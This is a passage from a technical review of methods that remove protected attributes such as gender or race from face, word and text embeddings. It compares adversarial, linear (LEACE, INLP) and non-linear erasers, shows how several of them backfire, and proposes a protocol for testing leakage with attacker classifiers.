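The encoder pays for the variance it discards, plus λ times the squared distance between the group means. The overall variances are 1.0625 and 0.625, so without removal it keeps the first coordinate. The group means there are 0.5 apart, so keeping it costs 0.25λ, and once λ exceeds 1.75 the encoder switches to the second coordinate. (Allowing it to keep any mixture of the two changes nothing, since the cost is then a weighted average of these two costs.)

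| | Logistic regression | Best non-linear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 1.75 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| λ above 1.75 | 50.0% | 66.1% |

The removal term worked as designed, but the better attacker gained 6 points. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the original embedding contains both coordinates and so reveals at least as much about the protected attribute as either one does.

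This example fits TEMPER only loosely. The example's removal term compares group means, whereas Öztürk and colleagues used a non-linear adversary, which would ideally favor the first coordinate. Their linear attacker was also close to chance already at λ = 0, so removal didn't replace a difference in means with a difference in spreads. If the explanation applies, the spreads must have differed from the start and become more different during training because the adversary was too slow or too weak to detect the change.

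The required differences are small, however. All templates have length 1, so an attacker can't use the overall length, but the groups can still differ in the directions along which they spread out. Suppose 21 of the 42 coordinates are 14% more spread out in group A, and the other 21 are 14% more spread out in group B. An attacker who adds up the squared coordinates in each set and compares the two sums is right about 72% of the time, which is close to the measured leakage. Rescaling the template doesn't affect that comparison. The explanation is therefore plausible, but many other non-linear differences would produce the same accuracy. Comparing the covariance matrices of the two groups at λ = 0 and λ = 3 would test the explanation directly.

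### Losing the variation that hides an attribute

A template also contains variation that has nothing to do with the attribute, and that variation makes the attribute harder to see. Take the coordinates with standard deviations 1 and 0.5 again, and add to each an independent random amount with standard deviation 1 that has the same distribution in both groups. The spreads become 1.41 and 1.12, which are much harder to tell apart:

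| Coordinates | Accuracy with the added variation | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% | 66.1% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 93.4% |

An encoder can remove variation unrelated to the group if another part of the original embedding also contains it. If one input is $e + n$ and another is $n$, where only $e$ depends on the group, a linear map can subtract the second from the first and leave $e$. On its own, $e$ reveals more about the group than $e + n$ does, but no more than the two inputs together.

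A removal term could push an encoder this way because most of the variation among faces distinguishes individuals. Removing that variation makes the embeddings more alike, so an adversary that is sensitive to scale does worse for a while. The effect depends on the encoder losing identity faster than it loses the attribute. Uniform shrinkage, as in the previous section's model, would not have this effect, because it weakens everything in the same proportion.

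The runs without the similarity term partly fit this pattern, since identity was almost gone at λ = 30 but gender was more predictable than before. However, Öztürk and colleagues' adversary received standardised templates, which should have removed most of the reward for making them alike. In the full method with a random start, leakage also rose by 11 points between λ = 3 and λ = 30, although the true match rate stayed above 80%. The version that started from principal components lost just as much identity and leaked less. Losing identity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise in leakage.

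The starting point may matter more than either explanation suggests. When the encoder starts from principal components, it gives the adversary a template that already separates people well, and it needs only modest changes to hide gender. From a random start, the encoder has to learn which directions to keep while responding to an adversary that is also still learning. It could easily settle on directions from which the adversary predicted gender poorly early in training. This too is a conjecture, but one could test it by training the randomly started encoder without a removal term until it recognises people well, then switching the term on.

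### Erasers that write the label into the data

One remedy for unequal spreads is to equalise them along with the means. Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that if all groups have the same moments up to order $N$, no classifier whose scores are polynomials of degree $N$ can have a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as the cross-entropy. For $N = 1$ this is linear guardedness. For $N = 2$ the groups need the same means and covariances, and the guarantee also covers classifiers that use squares and products of coordinates, like the one in the example with spreads of 1 and 0.5.

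They derive a formula called QLEACE that makes the means and covariances equal while changing the data as little as possible. It extends LEACE, a formula for equalising the means that the next section describes. For a single coordinate and groups of equal size, QLEACE moves each person from $x$ to

$$x' = \bar{m} + \frac{\bar{s}}{s_z}\,(x - m_z),$$

where $m_z$ and $s_z$ are the mean and standard deviation of the person's own group, and $\bar m$ and $\bar s$ are the averages of these over the groups. With more coordinates, a matrix for each group takes the place of the ratio $\bar s / s_z$.

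The formula uses the person's group, so the data-processing inequality doesn't cover this step. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose members of group A have the values 0 and 1 equally often, while three quarters of group B have the value 0.5 and the rest are split evenly between 0 and 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The best attacker guesses B for the value 0.5 and A otherwise, which is right 87.5% of the time.

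QLEACE gives both groups a standard deviation of 0.375. It scales group A by a factor of 0.75, so its values become 0.125 and 0.875, and group B by a factor of 1.5, so its values become −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. The groups now have equal means and standard deviations, so a quadratic classifier trained with cross-entropy loss learns nothing. But they no longer have any values in common, so an attacker who looks up the value can identify the group every time.

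Images have the same weakness on a larger scale. Pixel values have a fixed range, so before erasure all images lie in the same box. QLEACE stretches and tilts that box differently for each group, and a flexible enough network can learn to tell the groups apart by the resulting shapes.

Quirke and Belrose tested this on standard image collections, with the kind of object in the picture as the label to erase. They measured how hard the label was to learn by the *description length*, which is the area under a curve of the network's loss on held-out images against the number of training images. A lower value means that the network learns the label more easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, the results with standardised pixels were:

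| Network | Original images | After QLEACE | After the label-free version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer network | 7.14 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| Swin V2 (transformer) | 8.18 | 9.08 | 8.67 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 1.67 | 4.92 |

QLEACE made learning harder for the first three networks, as intended, but it made learning easier for ConvNeXt V2, cutting the description length by two thirds. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. It also happened with all their plain two- and three-layer networks on CIFARNet, another image collection, so it is not limited to large modern networks.

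ConvNeXt and Swin both learned more slowly at first after QLEACE than after any other form of erasure. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended below their loss on unedited images. Judged by final loss, QLEACE therefore backfired on Swin too, although Swin's slow start kept its description length above that of the original images. An auditor who stopped training the attacker after ten passes would have concluded that QLEACE was the most effective eraser.

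The label-free version in the last column first equalises the means of the classes and then deletes the directions in which their spreads differ most, so it removes only part of the difference in covariance. It applies the same transformation to every image, so it can't add information about the label. Even so, ConvNeXt learned to predict the label slightly more easily from these images than from the originals (4.92 against 5.09). Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions of highest variance acts as data augmentation, but a follow-up test was inconclusive.

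A method from medical imaging backfired for a related reason. It subtracts from each embedding the part that a regression predicts from the protected attribute, so it too needs every person's attribute at the time of release. He and colleagues applied it to their chest X-ray embeddings, which are meant to reveal a collapsed lung but not a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the subtraction raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the encoder. They added this exploratory analysis after their main experiment.

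The arithmetic of the data makes the increase unsurprising. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Imagine a coordinate that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Among patients with a collapsed lung it says nothing about the tube. Subtracting each group's mean changes it as follows:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1 → 0.12 | 1 → 0.89 |
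| No collapsed lung | 0 → −0.88 | 0 → −0.11 |

Both groups now have a mean of 0, but each of the four kinds of patient has a different value, so an attacker can identify everyone who has a tube from this one coordinate. Before the subtraction, an attacker who guessed "tube" for every collapsed lung would have reached a balanced accuracy of about 88%. Real embeddings are noisier, so the gain is smaller.

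Neither method explains the rise in Öztürk and colleagues' experiment. Their map uses attribute labels only during training, and afterward it processes every face the same way, without taking the person's gender as input.

### Which way leakage usually moves

In most experiments, a larger removal weight lowers the attacker's success. With TEMPER templates of 128 numbers, gender leakage fell from 72.0% at λ = 3 to 58.0% at λ = 300. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) trained networks to predict age while hiding other attributes, and found that a new classifier's balanced accuracy mostly declined as the adversarial term became stronger. But that classifier was a logistic regression, and a linear attacker would also have missed the rise in the randomly started face maps.

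The face experiments include some small exceptions, where leakage rose with stronger removal. When the removal weight for PASS increased from 30 to 100, the non-linear attacker's accuracy at predicting ethnicity rose from 71.9% to 74.2%, while the linear attacker's fell from 28.3% to 26.3%. The true match rate also fell, from 77.3% to 70.3%. The ethnicity version of the full TEMPER method with a random start leaked least at λ = 3 (28.8%) and leaked 30.6% at λ = 10. Differences of about 2 points in single runs may be due to chance.

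A larger swing occurred when Öztürk and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network that outputs 480 numbers. They trained it against a modest adversary that saw the standardised templates:

| λ | True match rate | Linear attacker | Neural-network attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 61.2% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 68.8% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 60.4% | 69.2% |
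| 300 | 12.0% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 51.7% | 68.8% |

Between λ = 300 and λ = 1,000, the non-linear attacker gained 10 points and the linear attacker gained nothing, much as in the randomly started maps. But between λ = 1 and λ = 10, the linear attacker gained 14 points while the non-linear one lost more than 8. At λ = 10, the linear attacker scored well above the 65.1% it reached on the original embeddings. A non-linear encoder can turn a pattern that only a non-linear classifier could use into one that a linear classifier can detect, so removal doesn't always make the attribute harder for linear attackers to recover and easier for non-linear ones.

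The trend can even depend on which non-linear attacker one uses. With a larger adversary that took three updates for each encoder update, the same kind of encoder gave these results:

| λ | True match rate | Neural-network attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| 10 | 7.1% | 59.4% | 61.8% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 51.0% | 62.5% |

From λ = 10 on, the strongest attacker is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the gender of a new template by a vote among the 51 most similar training templates, corrected for group size. Increasing λ from 3 to 30 reduced the neural network's gender predictions to chance, but the nearest-neighbour attacker did slightly better at λ = 30 than any attacker had at λ = 3. At λ = 30, the templates could no longer be used to identify anyone.

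## Do methods without a trained adversary avoid these failures?

Methods built on fixed formulas avoid the problem of an encoder and an adversary continually adjusting to each other during training. However, they can still miss non-linear patterns, and some would reward an encoder for moving the embeddings closer together.

### Deleting directions

The simplest methods assume that the attribute lies along a few directions and delete those. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then remove from every embedding the component along the classifier's weight vector $w$:

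$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\, w.$$

That classifier now gives everyone the same score. A new one can often predict the attribute from another direction, so the procedure repeats until linear classifiers do no better than guessing. With two groups, each round removes one dimension.

After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word vectors for words that lean male or female, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

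INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weight vector is usually not the best direction to delete. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that an embedding is linearly guarded exactly when all groups have the same mean embedding, so the directions that matter are those along which the group means differ.

- Suppose the means are equal. A linear classifier's average score in a group is the score it gives to the group's mean. Standard losses are convex, so replacing everyone's score with their group's average can't raise the expected loss. But with equal means, that replacement gives everyone the same score. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the classifier.
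- Suppose the means differ. With two groups of equal size, start logistic regression at fifty-fifty for everyone. The gradient of its loss with respect to its weights is $(\mu_0 - \mu_1)/4$, where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the group means. This isn't zero, so a small step toward $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ beats the constant guess.

It follows that for two groups, removing one direction is enough. Many maps do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the mean squared distance:

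$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales and rotates the data so that every direction has the same variance (whitening), and $W^{+}$ undoes this. $P$ keeps only the whitened directions that covary with the group labels. So the formula whitens an embedding, isolates the part that is linearly related to the attribute, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For two groups, with $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, overall mean $m$ and an invertible overall covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it simplifies to

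$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - m)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

Everyone moves along the line between the two means, by a distance that depends on all the coordinates.

Take two groups of equal size in two dimensions, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Over everyone together, each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The formula then gives

$$r(x_1, x_2) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_2,\; x_2\right).$$

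LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value that the second predicts, so someone at (2, 1) moves to (0.5, 1), and both group means move to (0, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalise the means, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.5. LEACE retains no extra information here, since both results depend only on $x_2$, but its output is closer to the original, which helps if a later component learned its task on the original embeddings.

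INLP does much worse on this example. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression is right 92.1% of the time, and its weights point along (2, −1). Deleting that direction leaves the group means 0.89 apart, so a second classifier is still right 60.9% of the time. The second round deletes the only remaining direction, so everyone ends up with the same embedding.

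INLP can collapse an embedding if it runs for too many rounds. LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions for k groups, and it has no removal weight to set too high. With two groups, it removes at most one dimension of a 512-dimensional embedding, so collapse is not a concern.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

On face embeddings, LEACE protects against linear attackers, as the theorem guarantees, but not against non-linear ones. In Öztürk and colleagues' tests, it lowered the linear attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, while the non-linear attacker's accuracy was 95.8% before and 96.0% after. LEACE had deleted only one of 512 directions, and the rest still contained enough information for the non-linear attacker to predict gender as well as before.

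Belrose and colleagues argue that linear erasure might suffice anyway. Interpretability researchers often find that neural networks represent features as directions in their internal vectors. If a network processes these vectors mostly linearly, equalising the means at every layer could stop it from using the attribute. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to each layer of a language model in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. This is a reasonable way to change how a particular network behaves, but it doesn't protect stolen templates from a thief's own classifier.

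Equalising the covariances as well as the means goes further, but it can backfire, as the CIFAR-10 experiments showed.

### Linear erasure among non-linear features

Another way to extend linear erasure is to compute many non-linear features of each embedding, such as products of coordinates, and delete a direction in the space of those features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) does this with kernels, which avoid computing the features explicitly. The method still trains an adversary, but only a linear one in the feature space. After a relaxation, the game is convex for one player and concave for the other, which makes it much better behaved than a game between two neural networks. A small network then learns to output vectors of the original size whose features match the cleaned ones.

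Before removal, classifiers with every kernel could predict gender from GloVe vectors with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards the results depended almost entirely on who was attacking:

| Kernel used for removal | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial attacker, fixed settings | Neural-network attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
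| Gaussian | 69% | 96–98%* | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% |

(* The polynomial attacker reached 98%, and a Gaussian attacker whose settings differed from those used for removal reached 96%.)

Removing an attribute with a polynomial kernel didn't protect even against classifiers using a polynomial kernel with different settings. Combining several kernels was no better. Akbari and colleagues explain that deleting a direction from one list of features stops only classifiers that are linear in those features, and another kernel corresponds to a different list.

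The method did little damage. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity was 0.400 before removal and at least 0.387 after. This is a limited success, because a small neural network still finds the attribute 97% of the time. Collapse is unlikely, because the method deletes one direction in the expanded space and the output network has to reproduce the rest.

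### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) proposes LEOPARD, a method that compares the groups' full distributions instead of their means. It learns an orthogonal projection, which keeps a chosen number of directions and deletes the others, to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. It computes this discrepancy with a sum of five kernels of different widths to reduce the dependence on any one width. A second version runs LEACE first, because minimising the discrepancy alone removed strong linear signals slowly.

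LEOPARD uses a projection, which either keeps a direction at full length or deletes it. It therefore can't shrink every direction a little, and it can't map everyone to the same point unless the data vary only along the deleted directions. It can still delete too much, because its objective counts the remaining directions but doesn't measure how useful they are.

FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods, train a non-linear network instead. They draw on rate–distortion theory, which deals with how many bits it takes to describe a set of vectors to a given precision. Widely spread vectors need more bits. Both methods spread out the embeddings within each group, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. This objective works against collapse, because identical embeddings need hardly any bits, but it doesn't guarantee that the groups end up with equal distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger also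 object that erasure has to be non-invertible, while both methods learn invertible functions that only become nearly non-invertible through training.

They ran all three methods under the same protocol on two datasets. The first was Bias in Bios, about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. The biographies were embedded with the language model BERT. The second was a set of tweets with sentiment and race labels, drawn from the same kind of dialect data as Elazar and Goldberg's.

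| Method | Gender leakage, biographies | Profession accuracy | Race leakage, tweets | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Chance is 53.5% for gender and 50% for race. The method in the last row keeps 150 directions for the biographies and 15 for the tweets. LEOPARD is clearly better on the biographies but worse on the tweets, where a linear map apparently has to delete a lot to weaken the race signal.

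Even the ranking on the biographies depends on the measure. By description length, gender was harder to learn after FaRM (237 kilobits) than after LEOPARD (192). The attackers were also fairly small networks. Akbari and colleagues, who didn't test LEOPARD, used a broader set of attackers and found that the best earlier method they tested on unmodified BERT embeddings still left leakage 8 to 12 points above chance, depending on the dataset. On embeddings from GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy to nearly chance, so an objective that opposes collapse can evidently still destroy information a user needs.

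### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, uses the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). This adds up the squared covariances between kernel features of one quantity and kernel features of another. With suitable kernels it is zero only when the two are independent, and for two groups it is proportional to the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If $x$ is the original embedding, $x_i$ the input to round $i$ and $h$ the output of that round, the encoder minimises

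$$\mathrm{HSIC}(h, z) - \tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h, x) - \tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h, x_i) - \tau_3\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h, y).$$

The first term removes the attribute $z$. The others, weighted by $\tau$, preserve information about the original embedding, the current input and the task label $y$. The last term is omitted when there are no task labels.

In each round, a small network first trains briefly on this objective. An eigenvalue calculation then selects functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the information to be preserved but not with the attribute, and these functions become the input to the next round. Every round produces a usable embedding with its own tradeoff between utility and leakage, so an operator can stop after any round.

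The shape of the curve depends heavily on how the attribute relates to the task. Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator, without task labels, to DeepMoji embeddings of tweets. They used a balanced dataset, in which race and sentiment were unrelated, and a skewed one, in which 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English.

| Race leakage | Sentiment accuracy, balanced data | Sentiment accuracy, skewed data |
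|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Reducing leakage to 55% cost less than 1 point on the balanced data and almost 15 on the skewed data.

The repeated rounds matter too. When the researchers trained one deeper encoder in a single step, neural-network attackers did no better than guessing at the gender in the biographies, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel was right about 80% of the time. After the eigenvalue step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The encoder had kept the gender information in a form that the networks had trouble learning. So an encoder can leave information where some attackers miss it, even if it was never trained against an attacker.

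### Shrinking under a kernel

Shrinking the representation can also lower a kernel measure without removing the protected attribute. If everyone in one group is at $a$ and everyone in the other is at $-a$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 is 1.73 for $a = 1$, 0.040 for $a = 0.1$ and 0.0004 for $a = 0.01$. A threshold at zero separates the groups perfectly in all three cases.

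Akbari and colleagues counter this by normalising each embedding to a fixed length before they compute the criterion. This stops embeddings from shrinking toward zero, but they could still cluster around a single vector of that length. A kernel width that scales with the typical distance between embeddings helps, because the width shrinks as the embeddings move closer together. In the example above, a width proportional to $a$ would give the same discrepancy for every value of $a$.

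Obliviator's preservation terms also help prevent collapse. A constant embedding scores zero on every term of the objective. Any embedding that is independent of the attribute but still related to the original scores below zero, which is better. If the encoder can produce such an embedding, full collapse is never the best solution, although training may not find one.

### Reconstructing with the attribute supplied

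The newest method has a simpler objective. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder $e$ together with a decoder $d$ that receives the person's attribute as well as the embedding:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - d(h, z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h, z), \qquad h = e(x).$$

The decoder already receives the attribute, so the embedding doesn't need to contain it. If the embedding were constant, the decoder could at best output each group's mean. The resulting large reconstruction error discourages this collapse.

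PFRNet had a similar decoder and still collapsed. The difference here is that shrinking the embeddings no longer makes the penalty much smaller, because Simai and colleagues rescale each embedding to length 1 before computing the criterion and reset the kernel width for every batch. However, they set a minimum width of 0.05, so bunching the embeddings more tightly than that could reduce the penalty again.

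They compared the method with both versions of Obliviator on the biographies, using the same attackers throughout. Each row compares profession accuracy at roughly equal gender leakage, where chance is 53.7%:

| Source of embeddings | Gender leakage | Encoder–decoder | Obliviator, without and with task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
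| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The encoder–decoder did better in every row, although it used no profession labels. On the tweets, it matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels at predicting mentions, and did better at predicting sentiment when leakage was low. These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs.

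They then attacked their embeddings with other kinds of classifiers:

| Attacker | Gender, biographies | Race, mention tweets | Race, sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention tweets, the nearest-neighbour attacker beat guessing by more than twice as much as the neural network did. A statistical test detected no dependence between the embeddings and race in samples of 1,000 tweets, but in samples of 5,000 it rejected independence 13 times out of 20 for the mention data and 10 out of 20 for the sentiment data. Embeddings independent of race would produce about one rejection in 20. The embeddings therefore still contain some information about race, but detecting it takes thousands of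 examples.

The method comes with a theorem. Suppose that the attribute $z$ and everything else about the person, $u$, are independent and together determine $x$, and that no two combinations of $z$ and $u$ give the same $x$. If $h$ is independent of $z$ and the decoder reconstructs $x$ perfectly, then no other function of $x$ that is independent of $z$ retains more information about $x$. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on finite data only approximates these conditions.

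Even under ideal conditions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that $h$ is useful without $z$. In the earlier coin-flip example, $h$ records only whether $u$ and $z$ match. This meets both conditions, but $h$ alone reveals nothing about $u$. For a related result, Simai and colleagues exclude such scrambling by assuming that any swapping of the values of $u$ changes their distribution. A fair coin violates this assumption, and so does a normal distribution, which is the same when flipped around its mean. The trained embeddings don't seem to have this problem, since new classifiers predict professions from $h$ alone.

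### Is the damage unavoidable?

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable, in general, to erase all non-linear traces of an attribute without damaging the rest of the embedding.

One difficulty is finding what to delete. Suppose that the coordinates of an embedding are each −1 or +1, independently and equally often, and that the attribute is the sign of the product of three of them. Deleting any one of the three erases the attribute and removes almost nothing else. But no single coordinate or pair gives any information about the attribute, and an embedding with 512 coordinates contains about 22 million triples. If the attribute depended on five coordinates, there would be about 288 billion combinations. An eraser that can't find the right combination has to delete far more than necessary or leave the attribute in place. Real embeddings may rarely be this difficult, but a general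 method would have to handle the ones that are.

The other reason is that the attribute overlaps with useful information, which more computation cannot fix. Simai and colleagues studied this in a simulation where an attribute depended to varying degrees on one of three useful quantities. Leakage stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the third became harder to recover as the attribute depended on it more strongly.

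Recent results show that much of the damage on standard benchmarks came from the methods, not from overlap. At 56% gender leakage on BERT embeddings, profession accuracy fell from the original 80% by about 6 points with the encoder–decoder and about 20 points with Obliviator. This progress makes the conjecture a weaker reason to give up on non-linear erasure in practice, but doesn't refute it, because the conjecture concerns all classifiers and all kinds of data. Akbari and colleagues describe guaranteeing optimal non-linear erasure as an open problem.

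LEOPARD, Obliviator and the encoder–decoder were also tested on easier problems than face recognition. Their tests used text embeddings, which only had to preserve a sentiment, a mention, a profession or the similarity between words. A face template has to distinguish thousands of people, many of whom differ in ways that also indicate their gender.

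## How should a claimed removal be tested?

If an attacker reliably predicts the protected attribute better than chance on new people, the representation leaks that attribute. An attacker that performs at chance doesn't show that the attribute has been removed, because the attribute's entropy minus the attacker's expected log loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the attribute.

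### What an attacker's score can prove

Suppose an attacker turns an embedding $h$ into a probability $q(z \mid h)$ for each group $z$. Its expected log loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(z \mid h)\right] = H(z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right].$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains for someone who reads the embedding perfectly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the true ones, $p$, and is never negative. Since $I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$, it follows that

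$$I(z; h) \;\ge\; H(z) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(z \mid h)\right].$$

The attribute's entropy minus the attacker's log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the attribute and the embedding. For unprotected face embeddings, Öztürk and colleagues report a gender entropy of 0.681 in their test set and a loss of 0.299 for their neural-network attacker, so the embeddings carry at least 0.382 units of information about gender, or 56% of the maximum. Logistic regression has a loss of 0.622, which gives a bound of only 0.059 for the same embeddings. An attacker that ignores the embedding and always outputs each group's overall share gives a bound of zero, even if the embedding reveals gender perfectly.

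The loss must be measured on people the attacker didn't train on, because a flexible attacker can memorise the labels of random vectors. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use the same difference to score how strongly a network encodes a concept. Their formula computes both losses on the samples used to fit the classifier, so the score can be too high. Because they use logistic regression for yes-or-no concepts, a score of zero doesn't rule out non-linear traces of the concept.

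The bound is also useless when the attacker is overconfident. On one set of TEMPER templates, the neural network predicted gender with 54.5% balanced accuracy, but its log loss was 1.057, so the bound is negative. An attacker that is right 54.5% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 95% has a loss of 1.39. If it gave its answer a probability of 54.5% instead, its loss would be 0.689, just below the 0.693 of guessing between two equal groups.

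Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, and it gives a bound of its own. For two equally weighted groups and a balanced accuracy $b$ of at least one half,

$$I(z;h) \;\ge\; \log 2 + b \log b + (1-b)\log(1-b).$$

This is 0.525 at an accuracy of 96%, 0.086 at 70.4%, 0.004 at 54.5% and zero at 50%.

### A test protocol

Each step below guards against a particular way of reporting too little leakage or too much success.

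| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the encoder, then train new attackers on the vectors that the system will store | Taking the training adversary's failure for removal |
| Use several families of attacker, including one designed against the method | Missing patterns that one kind of classifier can't learn |
| Standardise the attackers' inputs | Taking tightly bunched embeddings for uninformative ones |
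| Give the groups equal weight in training and scoring | Taking a habit of naming the largest group for a lack of information |
| Test on people who are absent from the training data | Counting recognised people as predicted attributes |
| Also train attackers on data similar to the test data | Taking a mismatch between datasets for removal |
| Score the attack within each task class | Missing leakage that cancels out overall |
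| Report the strongest attacker together with utility | Crediting a method for collapse |
| Compare with reductions that use no attribute labels | Crediting a method for what a shorter vector does anyway |

### Training the attackers

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that an adversary performing at chance is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. The result of a test also depends on which vectors the attackers receive. In the face experiments, the system combines several photographs of a person into one template, and averaging can make an attribute easier to detect. Without removal, the strongest attacker's accuracy rose from 96.0% on single photographs to 97.5% on combined templates. For one TEMPER setting, it rose from 52.0% to 52.9%, above the 52.5% limit that Öztürk and colleagues use for "near chance".

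The attackers came from four families: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest neighbours. The neural network was the strongest attacker on 127 of the 196 settings of earlier methods, and the support vector machine on 46. Logistic regression was also worth including, because it was the strongest on 14 of the 41 TEMPER settings with strong removal.

A general-purpose attacker can also fail against a method that only scrambles the template. PE-MIU cuts each template into blocks, shuffles them, and realigns them when comparing two templates. With blocks of 32 numbers, the standard neural network predicted ethnicity with 41.9% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Öztürk and colleagues then built an attacker that infers the original block order from a model of unprotected embeddings, and it reached 79.7% accuracy. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from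 the fact that the standard attacker could not undo the shuffle.

Standardisation and weighting are easy to overlook because training an attacker without them produces no error message. Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network without either step on the nearly collapsed templates described earlier. It labelled every face in the test set male and scored 50.0%. The properly trained network scored 70.4% on the same templates.

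That comparison changes two things at once, but other results show that weighting matters on its own. About 77% of the training images labelled for ethnicity show Caucasian faces. On templates that were not bunched together, the unweighted network reached 89.3% accuracy on its training data but assigned 96.1% of the test images to the Caucasian group, which makes up only a quarter of them. Its balanced accuracy was 27.3%, against 40.4% for the properly trained network. In another test, dividing each group's votes by its share of the training data, with no other change, raised nearest-neighbour attackers' scores from 26.6% to 37.6%.

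Akbari and colleagues also suggest checking whether a flexible classifier can fit its own training data. They argue that if it can't, this is stronger evidence of erasure than the visual maps of embeddings that earlier work relied on. But this check can mislead. The male-only network's training accuracy was 58.6%, exactly the share of men in the training data, so it had learned nothing about gender even though the templates still revealed it. The check is informative only if the classifier would have fitted the data had the attribute been present, and bunched inputs can prevent that.

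### Choosing the test data

High training accuracy can be equally misleading when the data include many photographs of each person. On a TEMPER model with 42 numbers and λ = 30, the neural network classified gender correctly for 88.7% of its training examples, but its balanced accuracy on new people was 51.7%. It had mostly learned to recognize the people in the training set. If the test set had contained other photographs of those people, the result would have looked like a serious gender leak, when it was largely a sign that face verification still worked.

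Testing a removal method on the data used to fit it can make the removal look more successful than it is. LEACE makes the group means equal on the data it is fitted to. As He and colleagues point out, a fully trained logistic regression on those data must therefore give everyone the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. This would happen with any dataset, so it is no evidence about new patients.

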